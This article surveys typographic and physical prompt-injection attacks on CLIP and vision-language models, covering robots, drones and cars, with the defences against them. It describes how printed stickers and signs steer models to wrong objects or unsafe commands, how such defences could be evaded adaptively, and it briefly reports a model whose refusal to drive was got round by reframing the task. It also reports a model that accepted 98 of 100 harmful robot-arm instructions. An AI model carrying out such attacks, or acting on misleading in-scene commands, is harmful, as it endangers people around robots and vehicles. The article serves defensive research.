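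The threshold matters little unless it is very strict. For ViT-H, thresholds of 0.5, 1 and 2 standard deviations selected 24, 15 and 4 heads, and accuracy on RTA-100 was 75.9%, 76.3% and 66.5% respectively. Finding the heads took less than a minute for each model and used 1,280 images with text added to the margins. Dyslexify's search took one to seven hours on the three models Hufe and colleagues timed, although they found that a much smaller set of images gave nearly the same heads.

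It may seem odd that random directions can reveal anything. Liu and colleagues argue that a few of them will happen to lie close to a real concept. If each direction has a probability *p* of being close enough, the number of draws needed to find at least one with probability *P* is

$$K \ge \frac{\log(1-P)}{\log(1-p)}$$

If *p* is 1%, about 300 draws give a 95% chance. The odds are better inside a single head than in the model's full vector space, because a head's space has fewer dimensions and mixes fewer concepts.

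This argument does not fully explain why the method works, because the final score averages over all the directions, including those that match no concept. The attribution formula may matter more than the directions. In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, the same team ranked heads by attribution without any learned concepts. For both models tested, that ranking predicted the effect of switching off each head at least as well as the team's text attribution score, which relied on a trained network.

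### How the CLIP defences compare

Liu and colleagues compared their method with Dyslexify and with Defense-Prefix, the learned token that goes before each class name. The table gives average accuracy over five CLIP models. The last column covers images to which an image-editing model added words in realistic forms, such as neon signs and speech balloons.

| Method | Clean ImageNet-100 | RTA-100 | Materzyńska set | PAINT set | Realistic synthetic text |
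|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 81.5% | 55.1% | 51.3% | 54.8% | 57.7% |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4% | 63.6% | 67.8% | 67.8% | 70.1% |
| Dyslexify, rerun by Liu and colleagues | 81.3% | 67.0% | 67.6% | 70.1% | 72.8% |
| Dyslexify, original figures | 81.0% | 68.5% | 70.7% | 72.2% | – |
| Liu and colleagues | 81.0% | 71.7% | 78.7% | 74.7% | 77.0% |

The new method has the highest average on every set of attacked images. On RTA-100, it leads the rerun of Dyslexify, which used only a small sample of images to score the heads, by 4.7 points, and Dyslexify's original results by 3.2 points. The ranking varies by model, and for ViT-L, Dyslexify's original results are higher on both RTA-100 (71.0% against 68.9%) and the PAINT set (76.4% against 68.9%).

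The comparison leaves out the preference training by Afzali and colleagues, which beat Defense-Prefix on RTA-100 by a similar margin but with different CLIP models. It is therefore unclear whether switching off attention heads or preference training is the better defence.

With the heads adjusted, the models still answered with the written word for 7% to 31% of attacked images, depending on the model and the test set. Before the adjustment, the range was 31% to 53%. Some images that the models stopped labeling with the written word got another wrong label instead. For ViT-B on RTA-100, the text confusion rate fell by 18 percentage points, but accuracy rose by only 12.

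The team's later method does not score higher on RTA-100, where its two versions average 69.9% and 70.8%. Its main advance is a way to switch off a head only when its output is stronger than is usual for a clean image. For the version that needs no examples with added text, this cut the average accuracy loss on clean images from 1.0 to 0.2 points but lowered accuracy on RTA-100 to 67.7%. Selective switching would probably not help a user who needs CLIP to read signs, since a useful sign should trigger the same heads as a misleading one.

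A much simpler defence beat Dyslexify in a test by Hufe and colleagues. They ran a text detector on each image, blurred any text it found, and gave the result to an unmodified CLIP. This raised average accuracy on attacked ImageNet-100 images from 52.3% to 76.8%, compared with 72.4% for Dyslexify, and changed clean accuracy by less than 0.3 points. Blurring adds work for every image, whereas switching off heads adds none once the search is complete. The researchers tested blurring only on text in computer fonts, so it might do worse on handwriting. But it is worth considering first for anyone who only wants a robust classifier. Studying the heads is useful mainly because it helps explain why the attack works.

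### Switching off features instead of heads

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, removed features rather than attention heads from CLIP's image encoder. They trained an autoencoder with 49,152 features on a small CLIP model, ViT-B/32, and compared each feature's average activation on clean ImageNet-100 images and copies with added words. They selected 495 features, about 1% of the total, made up of those that were clearly more active when text was present and others that pointed in similar directions. Setting these features to zero in the last layer lowered ImageNet accuracy by 0.7 points.

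| Defence | RTA-100 | PAINT set | Materzyńska set |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 63% | 54% |
| Defense-Prefix | 73% | 66% | 83% |
| Features switched off | 72% | 67% | 79% |
| Both | 73% | 67% | 88% |

Joseph and colleagues call this state-of-the-art performance, which is generous because their method alone beats Defense-Prefix only on the PAINT set, where one percentage point is about one photograph out of 110. Using both defences together worked best on the Materzyńska set and matched the best result on the others. They are easy to combine because one changes the image vectors and the other changes the label vectors. The undefended model here already scored 66% on RTA-100, so these figures are not directly comparable with those for the five larger models.

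The study also measured how precisely single features control CLIP's answers. Between 10% and 15% of features in the deeper layers could shift the output strongly toward a few words, and amplifying one of them moved nearly all the probability to "dragon". In a sample from one late layer, features controlled about 550 of 5,000 test words, while neurons controlled about 50. This is a reason to use features to remove one specific concept.

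### Little benefit for generative models

Liu and colleagues report "substantial gains" for generative models in their abstract, but the average gains in the seven models mentioned earlier were only 0.01 to 1.73 percentage points on RIO-Bench, a set of questions about images with misleading text.

These gains are small compared with the damage the attacks do. In the team's later tests, Gemma 3 12B answered 94.6% of questions correctly on clean images and 49.9% on the easiest attacked ones. Switching off the heads raised accuracy on those attacked images to 52.3%, recovering about one-twentieth of the loss.

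For Gemma 3 12B, the choice of which heads to switch off also hardly mattered. In a separate run on the easiest attacks, the model scored 51.7% with the selected heads switched off and 51.8% with a random set of the same size switched off. The selected heads did better only on the hardest attacks, by 0.9 points. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* therefore does not claim that its selection is better for generative models. Qwen3-VL 8B showed a small but statistically clear improvement of about two points. InternVL3.5 8B showed none, and when the researchers repeated the search on that model, they found largely different heads in its deepest layers.

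This is probably because the language model receives the patch vectors directly, so information about the letters can reach it even if no late head copies it elsewhere. Hufe and colleagues give the same reason for expecting Dyslexify to be less useful in models such as LLaVA.

Lu and colleagues point out that Dyslexify requires access to a model's internal components, so users cannot apply it to closed models.

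### Attacks designed to beat the defence

All the tests so far used attacks that took no account of the defence. A stricter test uses an adaptive attack, which the attacker designs knowing how the defence works. Hufe and colleagues acknowledge that testing against adaptive attacks is standard practice, but state that it is "not feasible" for typographic attacks because such attacks are not differentiable.

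They point out that many adaptive attacks rely on gradients. If an attacker can change an image in very small steps, a gradient shows which changes make a wrong answer more likely. Words can't be changed this way, because there is no small step from "pen" to "taxi". But an attacker can still search without gradients, by trying many words and keeping the ones that best fool the defended model.

Researchers have already used searches of this kind. Goh and colleagues found some of their most effective words by searching ImageNet's class names. Qraitem and colleagues found text and graphics that mislead CLIP-like models by searching a dataset for similar items. Those found for one model kept up to 90% of their effect on another, so an attacker could do some of the work without access to the target model.

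Research on the security of language models also considers attacks that don't need gradients. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes human testers as the most effective source of attacks tailored to a defence. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), the simulated attacker sees only how a defended web-browsing agent responds, and has up to ten rounds to improve a misleading page. The same approach would work against a CLIP model with some of its heads switched off.

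Hufe and colleagues warn that an attacker could design images that make the selected heads attend more strongly to the patches. This adaptive attack on the original model would not work against Dyslexify, which removes those heads, but an attacker could look for text that reaches the class token through the remaining ones. The large models can still read to some extent without the selected heads, which suggests that such routes exist. The paper on the later method lists attacks on unselected heads, heavily distorted letters and very low contrast as plausible ways around its defence, but does not test them. The published scores therefore measure protection against ordinary labels, and a determined attacker would probably succeed more often than those scores indicate.

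### Separate routes to a shared concept

Switching off fewer than 30 of CLIP's attention heads removed a large part of the attack's effect and left object recognition almost unchanged. Information about written words evidently reaches the class token largely through heads that CLIP does not need for recognising objects. This agrees with the projections by Materzyńska and colleagues, which separated reading from object recognition in CLIP's final vectors. The two abilities were easier to separate than one would expect if shared concepts caused the vulnerability.

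The selected heads also seem to respond to the look of writing more than to its meaning. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* scored the heads again using scrambled characters in place of real words. The new ranking was almost identical to the original for ViT-B (correlation 0.98) and similar for ViT-H (0.79). In ViT-B, blank borders also produced a fairly useful ranking, so some of the smaller model's "reading" heads may respond to the edges of images.

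The human brain similarly has a region that specialises in written words, and reduced activity there is often linked to dyslexia. In *Inducing Dyslexia in Vision Language Models*, Honarmand, Sharma and colleagues (2026) looked for corresponding units in vision-language models and disrupted them to simulate dyslexia.

This defence could work even if CLIP has multimodal neurons. Attention heads move information, and information about a word and an object could travel through different heads before activating the same neuron in a later layer. Switching off the heads that carry information about the word would stop it from activating an "iPod" neuron, while a photograph of an iPod could still activate it. The defence would work equally well if CLIP had no such neuron and merely matched both kinds of information to the same label. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would need to record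 the multimodal neurons before and after switching off the heads. Hufe and colleagues measured the model's answers and attention, but not those neurons' responses.

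## Misleading labels in front of robots and cars

In a simulated home, a printed sticker made a robot pick up the wrong object in 40 of 59 trials. The robot used CLIP to choose its target, so when the sticker misled CLIP, the robot acted on the error. Most studies of robots and cars score only a model's answers about a picture, not the actions that follow.

### A robot that fetches the sticker

The household experiment comes from *Not What You Asked For*, by Ali Iranmanesh and Peng Liu. They used HomeRobot, a benchmark in which a robot must find a named object in a furnished home, pick it up and put it down somewhere else. They ran all the trials in a simulator called Habitat.

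HomeRobot's standard software recognises objects with a detector called DETIC. According to Iranmanesh and Liu, DETIC is not susceptible to written words, so they added CLIP. DETIC still outlines each object, but CLIP compares a cropped picture of it with the name of the object the robot is looking for. If the best match has a cosine similarity above 0.28, that object becomes the target, whatever DETIC called it. The main result therefore concerns a weakness that the researchers built into the robot themselves, though they argue that the modified robot represents others that depend on CLIP. They also fooled an existing CLIP-based navigation system, EmbCLIP.

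The robot was unreliable even without stickers. In 1,199 trials it completed the task only 10 times, and in 860 it never found the object. In another 49 it failed only at the last step, putting the object down. Iranmanesh and Liu kept these 49 trials and the 10 successes so that they could attribute any new mistake to the sticker. They then added to each scene one sticker printed with the target object's name, placed where the robot would see it before the real object.

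The robot picked up the wrong object in 7 of the 10 trials and 33 of the 49, or 67.8% overall. In 37 of these 40 cases it picked up the sticker itself, and in the other three it picked up a knife.

The researchers call 67.8% an exact figure because they tested every suitable trial. The sample is small for predicting results in other homes or with other robots, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 55% to 78%. They also describe the viewing conditions as uncontrolled, but they chose positions that made the stickers easy to see, so stickers placed at random would probably work less often.

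### From a printed word to a knife in the gripper

The three trials with the knife show how a word can change what a robot does:

1. DETIC draws a box around a knife. The sticker is partly hidden behind it, but some of the writing falls inside the box.
2. CLIP compares the picture in the box with the name of the wanted object. Without stickers, wrong objects scored between 0.17 and 0.25 and the right ones between 0.28 and 0.30. The writing lifts the knife's score above 0.28.
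3. The software relabels the knife as the wanted object and stores that label in a three-dimensional map of the home.
4. The planning software looks up the wanted object in the map and steers the robot to the knife.
5. The robot picks up the knife and carries it to the destination.

In all 40 failures, the robot acted on the stored label without checking it again. Sometimes it detected the sticker early, explored elsewhere for several seconds and then came back for it. Picking up the sticker is easier in the simulator than it would be in a real home, because a simulated "pick" succeeds if the robot is close enough, while a real gripper might struggle to lift a flat sticker.

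A higher threshold would not help, because the real object never scored above 0.30. Iranmanesh and Liu expect a sticker to score in the same range as the object it names. The sticker might score higher, since the pictures of single words that Lin and colleagues tested averaged 0.317 with OpenAI's CLIP.

Iranmanesh and Liu blame CLIP's joint embedding space, but in the 37 trials where the robot took the sticker, CLIP only had to match a printed word with the same word typed, which does not require a concept shared between the object and its name. The robot's design caused much of the failure, because it let a single score above the threshold fix a label in the map and discard DETIC's competing label.

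The researchers propose three defences but tested none. The robot could require several views before storing a label, treat any crop containing printed text as suspect, or run CLIP again just before grasping. Running CLIP again looks weak against their own attack, since the sticker was still in view when the robot picked up its target, and CLIP would probably read it again. Treating text as suspect would also flag many ordinary bottles and boxes.

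### Questions about street scenes

For driving, researchers have mostly tested these attacks by asking generative models about pictures. *SceneTAP* (Cao, Xing and colleagues, 2024) used a vision-language model to plan misleading text that would look natural to a passer-by in its surroundings. According to Iranmanesh and Liu, this text misled leading models even when placed in physical environments.

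In *Towards Transferable Attacks Against Vision-LLMs in Autonomous Driving with Typography*, Chung, Gao and colleagues (2024) had a language model write a false answer to each question, then added that answer to the picture. They tested Qwen-VL, Imp, VILA and LLaVA on 1,000 questions about real driving scenes from the LingoQA dataset, and on counting questions about simulated traffic. The table shows how often an automatic judge found that a model's answer under attack still agreed with its original one, so lower figures mean a stronger attack.

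| Model | LingoQA | Counting |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL | 33.3% | 19.5% |
| Imp | 47.6% | 17.0% |
| VILA | 54.2% | 17.5% |
| LLaVA | 40.2% | 34.5% |

Misleading labels changed the models' counts more easily than their longer answers about what was happening or what the car should do. In one example, Qwen-VL first recommended a dangerous manoeuvre but changed its answer as it reasoned about the risk. Chung and colleagues call their physical tests, which involved no moving vehicles, "toy experiments".

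They suggest that training on visual and word tokens as one sequence blurs the distinction between them, so text in the picture can match the wording of the question better than the scene does. They measured only the models' answers, so this remains a hypothesis.

### Signs that change a decision

In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) searched for signs that would lead GPT-4o and a smaller open model, InternVL2.5 8B, to make the decision an attacker wants. In one task, a misleading label on a civilian car makes a drone's software mistake it for a police car. In the driving task, the signs carry commands instead of labels. The table shows how often each model gave the attacker's answer on pictures the team had not used to design the signs.

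| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL2.5, no sign | InternVL2.5, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a roof for a drone to land on | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Finding a police car from a drone | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Choosing a car's next move | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |

InternVL2.5 made many of these mistakes even without a sign, so the signs affected it less than the last column suggests. Burbano and colleagues think the attacks carried over better to GPT-4o because it is better at reading text.

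The team adapted SceneTAP to their tasks for comparison. On the pictures used to design the attacks, it fooled GPT-4o in 77.0% of the police-car cases, 55.7% of the driving cases and 6.3% of the landing cases.

They also tested printed signs on a small robot car in a university building, with a second robot car blocking its way. GPT-4o told the car to proceed in 4.3% of cases without a sign, and in 87.8% or 92.5% with one, depending on where the sign was. For InternVL2.5, the rate rose from 17.4% to 54.3% or 42.1%. These percentages measure the models' commands in response to photographs from the car's camera, not collisions.

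In one explanation, GPT-4o mentioned the vehicle ahead, warned that moving forward could lead to a collision, and then told the car to proceed because the sign suggested it was safe. It had evidently recognized the vehicle, which suggests that the error came more from how the model weighs text it has no reason to trust than from confusing objects with their names.

### What a photograph leaves out

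A moving camera sees a sign from changing distances and angles, and sometimes hardly at all. In the household study, 19 of the 59 stickers had no effect, which Iranmanesh and Liu attribute to poor angles, obstructions and badly framed crops. But these conditions do not reliably prevent an attack. In *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested printed commands on a ground vehicle with a camera and report success rates above 80% despite changes in distance, text rotation, lighting and motion blur. It is less clear whether attacks work in bad weather. Burbano and colleagues state that theirs can, while UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026) lists heavy rain among the conditions the team still plans to test.

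Repeated views can help either the attacker or the robot, depending on how the robot combines them. Suppose a sign fools a model in 20% of views and the robot gets ten independent views. If a single bad view is enough to cause a failure, as it was for the household robot, the chance of failure is $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or 89%. If the robot acts only when at least six views agree, the chance is about 0.6%. Real views are far from independent, because a sign that is legible in one frame is usually legible in the next. Waiting for views to agree would therefore help less than this calculation suggests.

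Other sensors help against a misleading label only if the robot uses them to check it. The household robot used its depth camera to locate objects, but not to correct CLIP's identification of them. A car with a separate collision sensor might brake even after a model had output a command to proceed, but this cannot be measured by scoring the model's commands on photographs.

### Wrong answers and harmful actions

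Two of these experiments clearly measured what a machine did after a wrong answer, and both were simulations. In the household study, one of the two, the robot delivered the wrong thing in seven trials and carried it to the destination in 33 more. It mostly carried a sticker, which is more a failed errand than an injury, but the case with the knife is more worrying.

The other is a drone landing that Burbano and colleagues ran in a flight simulator. Without a sign, the drone always chose a clear roof over one covered in debris. When a sign labeled the debris-covered roof safe, the drone chose that roof in 92% of runs, even though its height, its angle and the lighting varied. Ling and colleagues tested planning and navigation as well as question answering, but they defined a successful attack by the model's output.

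A model's answer does not always lead to the matching action. *VLADriveBench* (2026) describes tests in which researchers replaced the written reasoning of a driving model called ORION. When the new reasoning called for acceleration, the model planned a longer path, as expected. But when the simulated car followed those plans step by step, it went slightly slower than usual, at 6.35 metres per second compared with 6.45. *ICR-Drive* (2026) argues for testing in a running simulation because misread instructions can compound into missed routes and traffic violations.

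Even a correct answer can cause trouble if it comes late. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) studies how text in a scene can make a robot's model reason for longer, a delay that accuracy scores don't measure.

Newer driving tests still do not measure how misleading signs affect these models. *ReasonBreak* (2026) examines driving models that reason in words, both on single decisions and in continuous driving, but it corrupts their typed input, not the signs in the scene. *DrivingBench* (2026) comes closest to real conditions, with general-purpose models driving a Toyota Corolla, but it tests driving ability. Its results are also a reason not to rely on a model's own caution as a later check. GPT-6 Astra refused to drive in an empty car park until the researchers reframed the task, yet in a separate test it refused only 2 of 100 harmful instructions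 for a robot arm.

None of these studies describes anyone using a misleading sign against a working robot or car outside research. UC Santa Cruz presents its work as a way to design defences before attackers exploit the weakness. There may be no known cases partly because there are few targets. In January 2026, Ling and colleagues wrote that vision-language models were still too slow for the safety-critical parts of driving, and that cars used them mainly to describe and explain the scene.

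## Ignoring misleading text while still reading useful text

Most defences developed for CLIP make the model less sensitive to text, but a generative model has to answer questions about signs, menus and charts, sometimes when the same picture also contains a misleading label. For each question, it must work out which visible words are relevant.

RIO-Bench tests whether models can ignore misleading text while still reading useful text. A short round of extra training brought models close to doing both on this benchmark. Prompts that told models to concentrate on the visual content often made them worse at reading.

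### Four tests of the same scene

In *Read or Ignore?*, Waseda, Yamabe and colleagues (2025) built RIO-Bench from TextVQA, whose photographs come from a collection with object labels. Each of the 3,166 test photographs therefore has one question about an object and one about text. They ask each question about the original photograph and about copies with misleading text added. Because the scene stays the same, differences in a model's scores cannot be due to one test having easier pictures.

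In the object question, the model has to pick which of four objects is in the picture. The attack consists of writing one of the three wrong options on the photograph. At the hard level, the written word names something in the same narrow category as the true object, and at the easy level it names something much less similar. The four options are the same at every level, so any difference in accuracy between levels comes from the written word.

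For the text question, a language model wrote a short wrong answer, such as "Go" where the correct answer is "Stop". The researchers added it without covering any original text, and placed it closer to the relevant text at the hard level than at the easy level. They avoided the closest positions, where even people might not have known which text the question meant.

The table shows averages over the difficulty levels. Random guessing would score 25% on the object questions. The text questions are open-ended, and an answer gets full credit if enough of the ten people who answered the same question gave the same answer.

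| Model | Object, clean | Object, attacked | Text, clean | Text, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5 7B | 93.5% | 73.7% | 49.5% | 45.1% |
| LLaVA 1.5 13B | 92.5% | 68.3% | 54.5% | 49.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 96.9% | 65.9% | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 96.1% | 72.4% | 84.0% | 78.9% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 95.5% | 59.2% | 65.5% | 56.2% |
| SmolVLM 2B | 92.1% | 51.3% | 72.3% | 66.3% |

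Misleading text lowered the models' scores by 20 to 41 points on object questions but only 4 to 9 on text questions. These drops are not strictly comparable, because only the object question lists the attack word among its options. Similar attack words lowered scores more, with Qwen2.5-VL scoring 71.5% at the easy level and 58.0% at the hard one.

Waseda and colleagues also asked the models to name the objects without giving them options. An answer earned a point if a correct label was among the five labels closest to it in meaning, and lost a point if the attack word was among them. Llama 3.2 Vision's score fell from 57.6 to 13.0 under attack. At the hard level, a correct answer may lose a point because the attack word has a similar meaning.

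Liu and colleagues later tested seven models from three newer families on the attacked object questions. Average accuracy ranged from 44.4% for Gemma 3 4B to 70.1% for Qwen3-VL 8B. The 30B version of Qwen3-VL scored only 65.0%, although Westerhoff and colleagues had associated larger language models with greater robustness.

### Prompts that direct the model to the picture

The simplest defence is to change the prompt. *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions* (Cheng, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) tested this on TypoD, a set of questions about objects, colours, object counts and everyday knowledge. Printing a wrong answer on the images lowered LLaVA 1.5's accuracy from 87.3% to 45.2%. Telling the model to describe the image's visual details before answering raised its accuracy on the attacked images to 74.0%.

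Cheng and colleagues explain this partly by noting that once the model has written "a red, round fruit with a stem", its final answer can draw on those words as well as on the image. Simply telling the model to ignore the text is less reliable. Qraitem, Tasnim and colleagues (2024), in *Vision-LLMs Can Fool Themselves with Self-Generated Typographic Attacks*, found that this instruction helped GPT-4V the most and LLaVA a little, but made InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 less accurate.

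These results don't show how such prompts affect a model's ability to read text. Waseda and colleagues used RIO-Bench to test a prompt adapted from Cheng's. Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy rose from 65.9% to 76.1% on questions about objects in attacked images, but fell from 84.6% to 71.4% on questions about text in clean images. Qwen3-VL got worse at both and Llama 3.2 Vision improved at both, so the effect depends on the model. The prompt also doubled the time per answer.

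An application could use the prompt only for questions about objects, but it would need a way to tell them apart from questions about text. Some questions also require both recognizing objects and reading text, such as which of two bottles is cheaper.

### Training on both kinds of question

Waseda and colleagues compared two ways of training the models further, each with 16,000 examples. The first used only object questions with misleading words on the images, which rewards a model for ignoring text. The second used equal numbers of attacked object questions and attacked text questions. The table shows Qwen2.5-VL's results with each kind of training and with the prompt.

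| Defence | Object, clean | Object, attacked | Text, clean | Text, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.9% | 65.9% | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Prompt to describe the image first | 96.6% | 76.1% | 71.4% | 68.4% |
| Training on object questions | 98.4% | 99.0% | 80.9% | 72.8% |
| Training on both kinds | 98.0% | 98.5% | 84.3% | 85.3% |

Training on object questions alone almost eliminated errors on attacked object questions but made the models worse at reading text. The loss was much greater for LLaVA 13B, whose accuracy on clean text questions fell from 54.5% to 15.3%. This model would have looked successful if tested only on object questions. Training on both object and text questions gave nearly the same protection and kept LLaVA 13B's reading score at 53.2%.

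The improvement came mainly from training the language model. Training only Qwen2.5-VL's image encoder gave 62.3% accuracy on attacked object questions, slightly worse than no training. Training only the language model raised this to 98.5%, and accuracy on attacked text questions was 84.7%. Training LLaVA 7B's encoder did improve its answers to attacked object questions, but made it worse at reading text.

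This is evidence that much of the vulnerability in these models comes from how they use text. The encoder represented the apple and its label exactly as before, but the language model learned to give the right answer. This explanation also fits the very small gains Liu and colleagues got by switching off attention heads in the encoder.

What the models learned is less certain. After training on both kinds of question, Qwen2.5-VL scored 98.0% on clean object questions and 99.2% on those with the hardest attacks. On TypoD, where each question had two options, it scored 94.5% on clean images and 98.0% on attacked ones. A model that ignored the added word should score no higher with it than without it. The trained model may instead have learned that an option written on the image is wrong, which makes the question easier.

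If so, the model might reject "apple" for an apple with a correct label. But accuracy did not fall on the clean photographs, which contain plenty of ordinary writing, so the model may apply the rule only to text that looks digitally added. All the attacks in training and testing used such text. Testing the trained models on handwritten notes, some of which name the object correctly, would help settle this.

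The ability to read did carry over to other material. On four sets of questions about diagrams, charts, documents and infographics, Qwen2.5-VL averaged 85.1% before training and 84.7% after training on both kinds of question. Training on object questions alone lowered the average to 77.6%, and the prompt lowered it to 62.1%.

### Which words mislead a model

Many early tests used a randomly chosen wrong label, but Qraitem and colleagues used models to choose the most confusing one. In one version, LLaVA picked the category most similar to the true one. In another, GPT-4V generated a wrong label and a sentence to make it more believable. For example, the text added to a photograph of an old Volkswagen called the car an Audi and attributed its dated look to a deliberate revival of an old design.

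Without added text, the four models in the study scored 52.9% on average. A random label lowered this to 36.4%, and GPT-4V's suggestions lowered it to 19.7%. GPT-4V's own score fell only from 72.7% to 66.0% with random labels, but to 31.8% with its own suggestions. Scores on clean images were low partly because the questions offered several similar options, such as closely related dog breeds.

These attacks also differ from image to image, so a defence cannot rely on spotting the same word repeatedly. *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting* requires a different text for each image in a set, because repeating one text makes an attack easier to notice. One of its strategies assigns texts first to the images that are hardest to attack.

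A word's effect also depends on the question. In their work on SceneTAP, Cao and colleagues found that misleading text worked best when it was relevant to both the question and the image, and worst when it was relevant to neither. The word "blue" on a photograph of a red car could change the answer to a question about the car's colour, but probably not to one about the number of wheels. Text irrelevant to both should therefore do little harm, and the defence QuISE replaces suspicious text with text of this kind.

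### How QuISE replaces suspicious text

Lu and colleagues designed QuISE for models whose internal components are inaccessible, including commercial ones. It needs no training and works by editing the image:

1. The model answers the question using the original image.
2. The model reads the text in the image, and a separate text-recognition program locates it. The model then selects any text that could affect its answer. If there is none, QuISE keeps the original answer.
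3. An image-editing program removes the selected text. The model checks a list of abstract words and accepts only those that have nothing to do with the question or the rest of the image.
4. QuISE makes two edited images, each with a different accepted word in place of the selected text, and the model answers the question for both.
5. If the two new answers are valid and identical, QuISE uses that answer. Otherwise, it keeps the original one.

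Suppose someone asks what object is on a table, and the model answers "iPod" because the apple there is labeled "iPod". QuISE makes two copies of the image, replacing the label with "theory" in one and "balance" in the other. If the model answers "apple" for both copies, QuISE changes the original answer to "apple".

Lu and colleagues measured the results using two rates. The recovery rate is how often the defence corrects the answer to a question that the model got right on the clean image but wrong on the attacked one. The harm rate is how often the defence turns a correct answer on an attacked image into a wrong one.

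Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly on clean images, and an attack makes 400 of those answers wrong. If the defence corrects 280 of the 400, the recovery rate is 70%. If it also makes five of the 500 remaining correct answers wrong, the harm rate is 1%. Accuracy on the attacked images rises from 50% to 77.5%, assuming that the 100 answers that were wrong on clean images stay wrong.

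The next table shows accuracy on 8,558 attacked images from SCAM, SceneTAP and SELF. More than half of the images come from SELF, which contains the attacks by Qraitem and colleagues. The "prompt" column shows accuracy with a defence that instructs the model to look for suspicious text or logos before it answers.

| Model | No defence | Prompt | QuISE | QuISE recovery rate | QuISE harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
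| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 46.8% | 52.0% | 78.0% | 73.9% | 0.8% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 8B | 43.8% | 46.2% | 73.3% | 75.0% | 0.5% |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 33.2% | 45.2% | 63.4% | 70.3% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7% | 71.9% | 85.8% | 67.9% | 0.8% |

QuISE corrected most of the errors on every model. The prompt corrected only 19% to 29% of them and made 2% to 13% of the correct answers wrong, which left GPT-4.1-mini slightly worse overall. On SELF alone, QuISE raised GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy by 22 points, to 76.7%. InternVL3.5 reached only 39.2% on SELF even with QuISE, so many errors remain when the misleading text is well chosen.

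QuISE also queries the model several times for each question with suspicious text, which makes it slower and more expensive than answering once. Lu and colleagues did not test it against an attacker who knows how it works.

### When the question is about the text

The two replacement words are meant to preserve correct answers to questions that require reading. If someone asks what the label on the apple says, the model answers "iPod" for the original image and should answer "theory" and "balance" for the edited ones. Because the answers for the two edited images differ, QuISE keeps "iPod".

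QuISE works less well when different words can lead to the same answer. Suppose the question is "Does the sign say Stop?" and the sign does. After QuISE replaces "Stop" with two unrelated words, the model should answer "no" both times. Because the two answers agree, QuISE would replace a correct "yes" with a wrong "no".

Lu and colleagues measured how much QuISE impairs reading, using 1,000 clean images whose questions could only be answered by reading the text. With QuISE, Qwen2.5-VL kept 80.5% of its usual score. The 0.8% harm rate does not include this loss because it covers only attacked images.

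Checking for agreement still preserves much more of the reading score. Qwen2.5-VL kept only 40.5% of its score with a single edited image and no comparison, but 83.2% when three edited images had to agree. This requirement lowered the recovery rate from 73.9% to 72.4%. Deleting the selected text instead of replacing it protected slightly better against attacks, but the three open models kept 37 to 42 percentage points less of their reading scores than with QuISE.

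Training on both kinds of question seems to reduce accuracy on text questions less. Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on clean text questions barely changed after the training by Waseda and colleagues, although they used a different selection of questions. But this training requires access to the model's weights, so QuISE is more practical for closed models. QuISE works best for questions about objects, and a user who mostly asks about documents would probably do better without it.

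### Telling the image encoder what to look for

Both defences rely on the language model to handle the text after the encoder has processed the image. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (Mao, Lin and Chu, 2026) instead gives the instruction to the encoder. Its method, LIVE, uses SigLIP's text encoder to turn an instruction into a vector. A learned layer converts this vector into extra tokens, which enter the vision transformer alongside the image patches. The encoder can therefore produce different vectors for the same image, depending on the instruction.

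Mao and colleagues trained the encoder on about 16.4 million combinations of an ImageNet photograph, a question and an answer. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the questions and answers. Training brings the image's vector close to the vector of the correct answer. Gemini is needed only to create the training data.

The example is again an apple labelled "iPod". The encoder attends to the label when the instruction mentions the text, and to the apple when it mentions the fruit. On ImageNet photographs with a wrong class name added, however, the instruction "Ignoring text, what is the object?" gave an accuracy of 51.5%, only slightly above the original SigLIP 2 encoder's 48.3%. Accuracy at reading the added word rose much more, from 10.5% to 39.0%.

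LIVE was therefore much better at making the encoder read text than ignore it. The wording of the instruction may be one reason. Mao and colleagues note that text encoders can struggle with negation, and "ignoring text" still mentions text. LIVE's training also seems to have weakened ordinary classification, which may partly explain the small gain under attack. Even without an attack, one version classified only 49.3% of ImageNet images correctly with no instruction and 68.2% with the best instruction the researchers found.

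QuISE protects much better than LIVE in its own tests, though those tests used different models and tasks. But LIVE needs only one pass through an encoder and could work in systems without a language model, such as image search. A generative model has less need for a specially instructed encoder, since the results on RIO-Bench suggest that its language model can learn to choose between the object and the text.

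### Text that people and models read differently

QuISE can replace only the text it finds. İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (2026) show in *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* that finding all the readable text can be difficult. They made 300 images in which two messages of the same length occupy the same space. Thin, sharp outlines spell one message, such as "SORRY ROBOT", and soft shading spells the other, such as "HAPPY HUMAN".

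Ten people and six commercial models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, transcribed the images at two sizes. The table shows how often they got a whole message exactly right. The ranges cover all six models and two prompts, a simple request to transcribe the text and one that explained the two layers.

| Image size in pixels | Message | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
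| 512 × 512 | Outlined | 99.7% | 80.3–99.7% |
| 512 × 512 | Shaded | 96.3% | 0–1.0% |
| 64 × 64 | Outlined | 0% | 0% |
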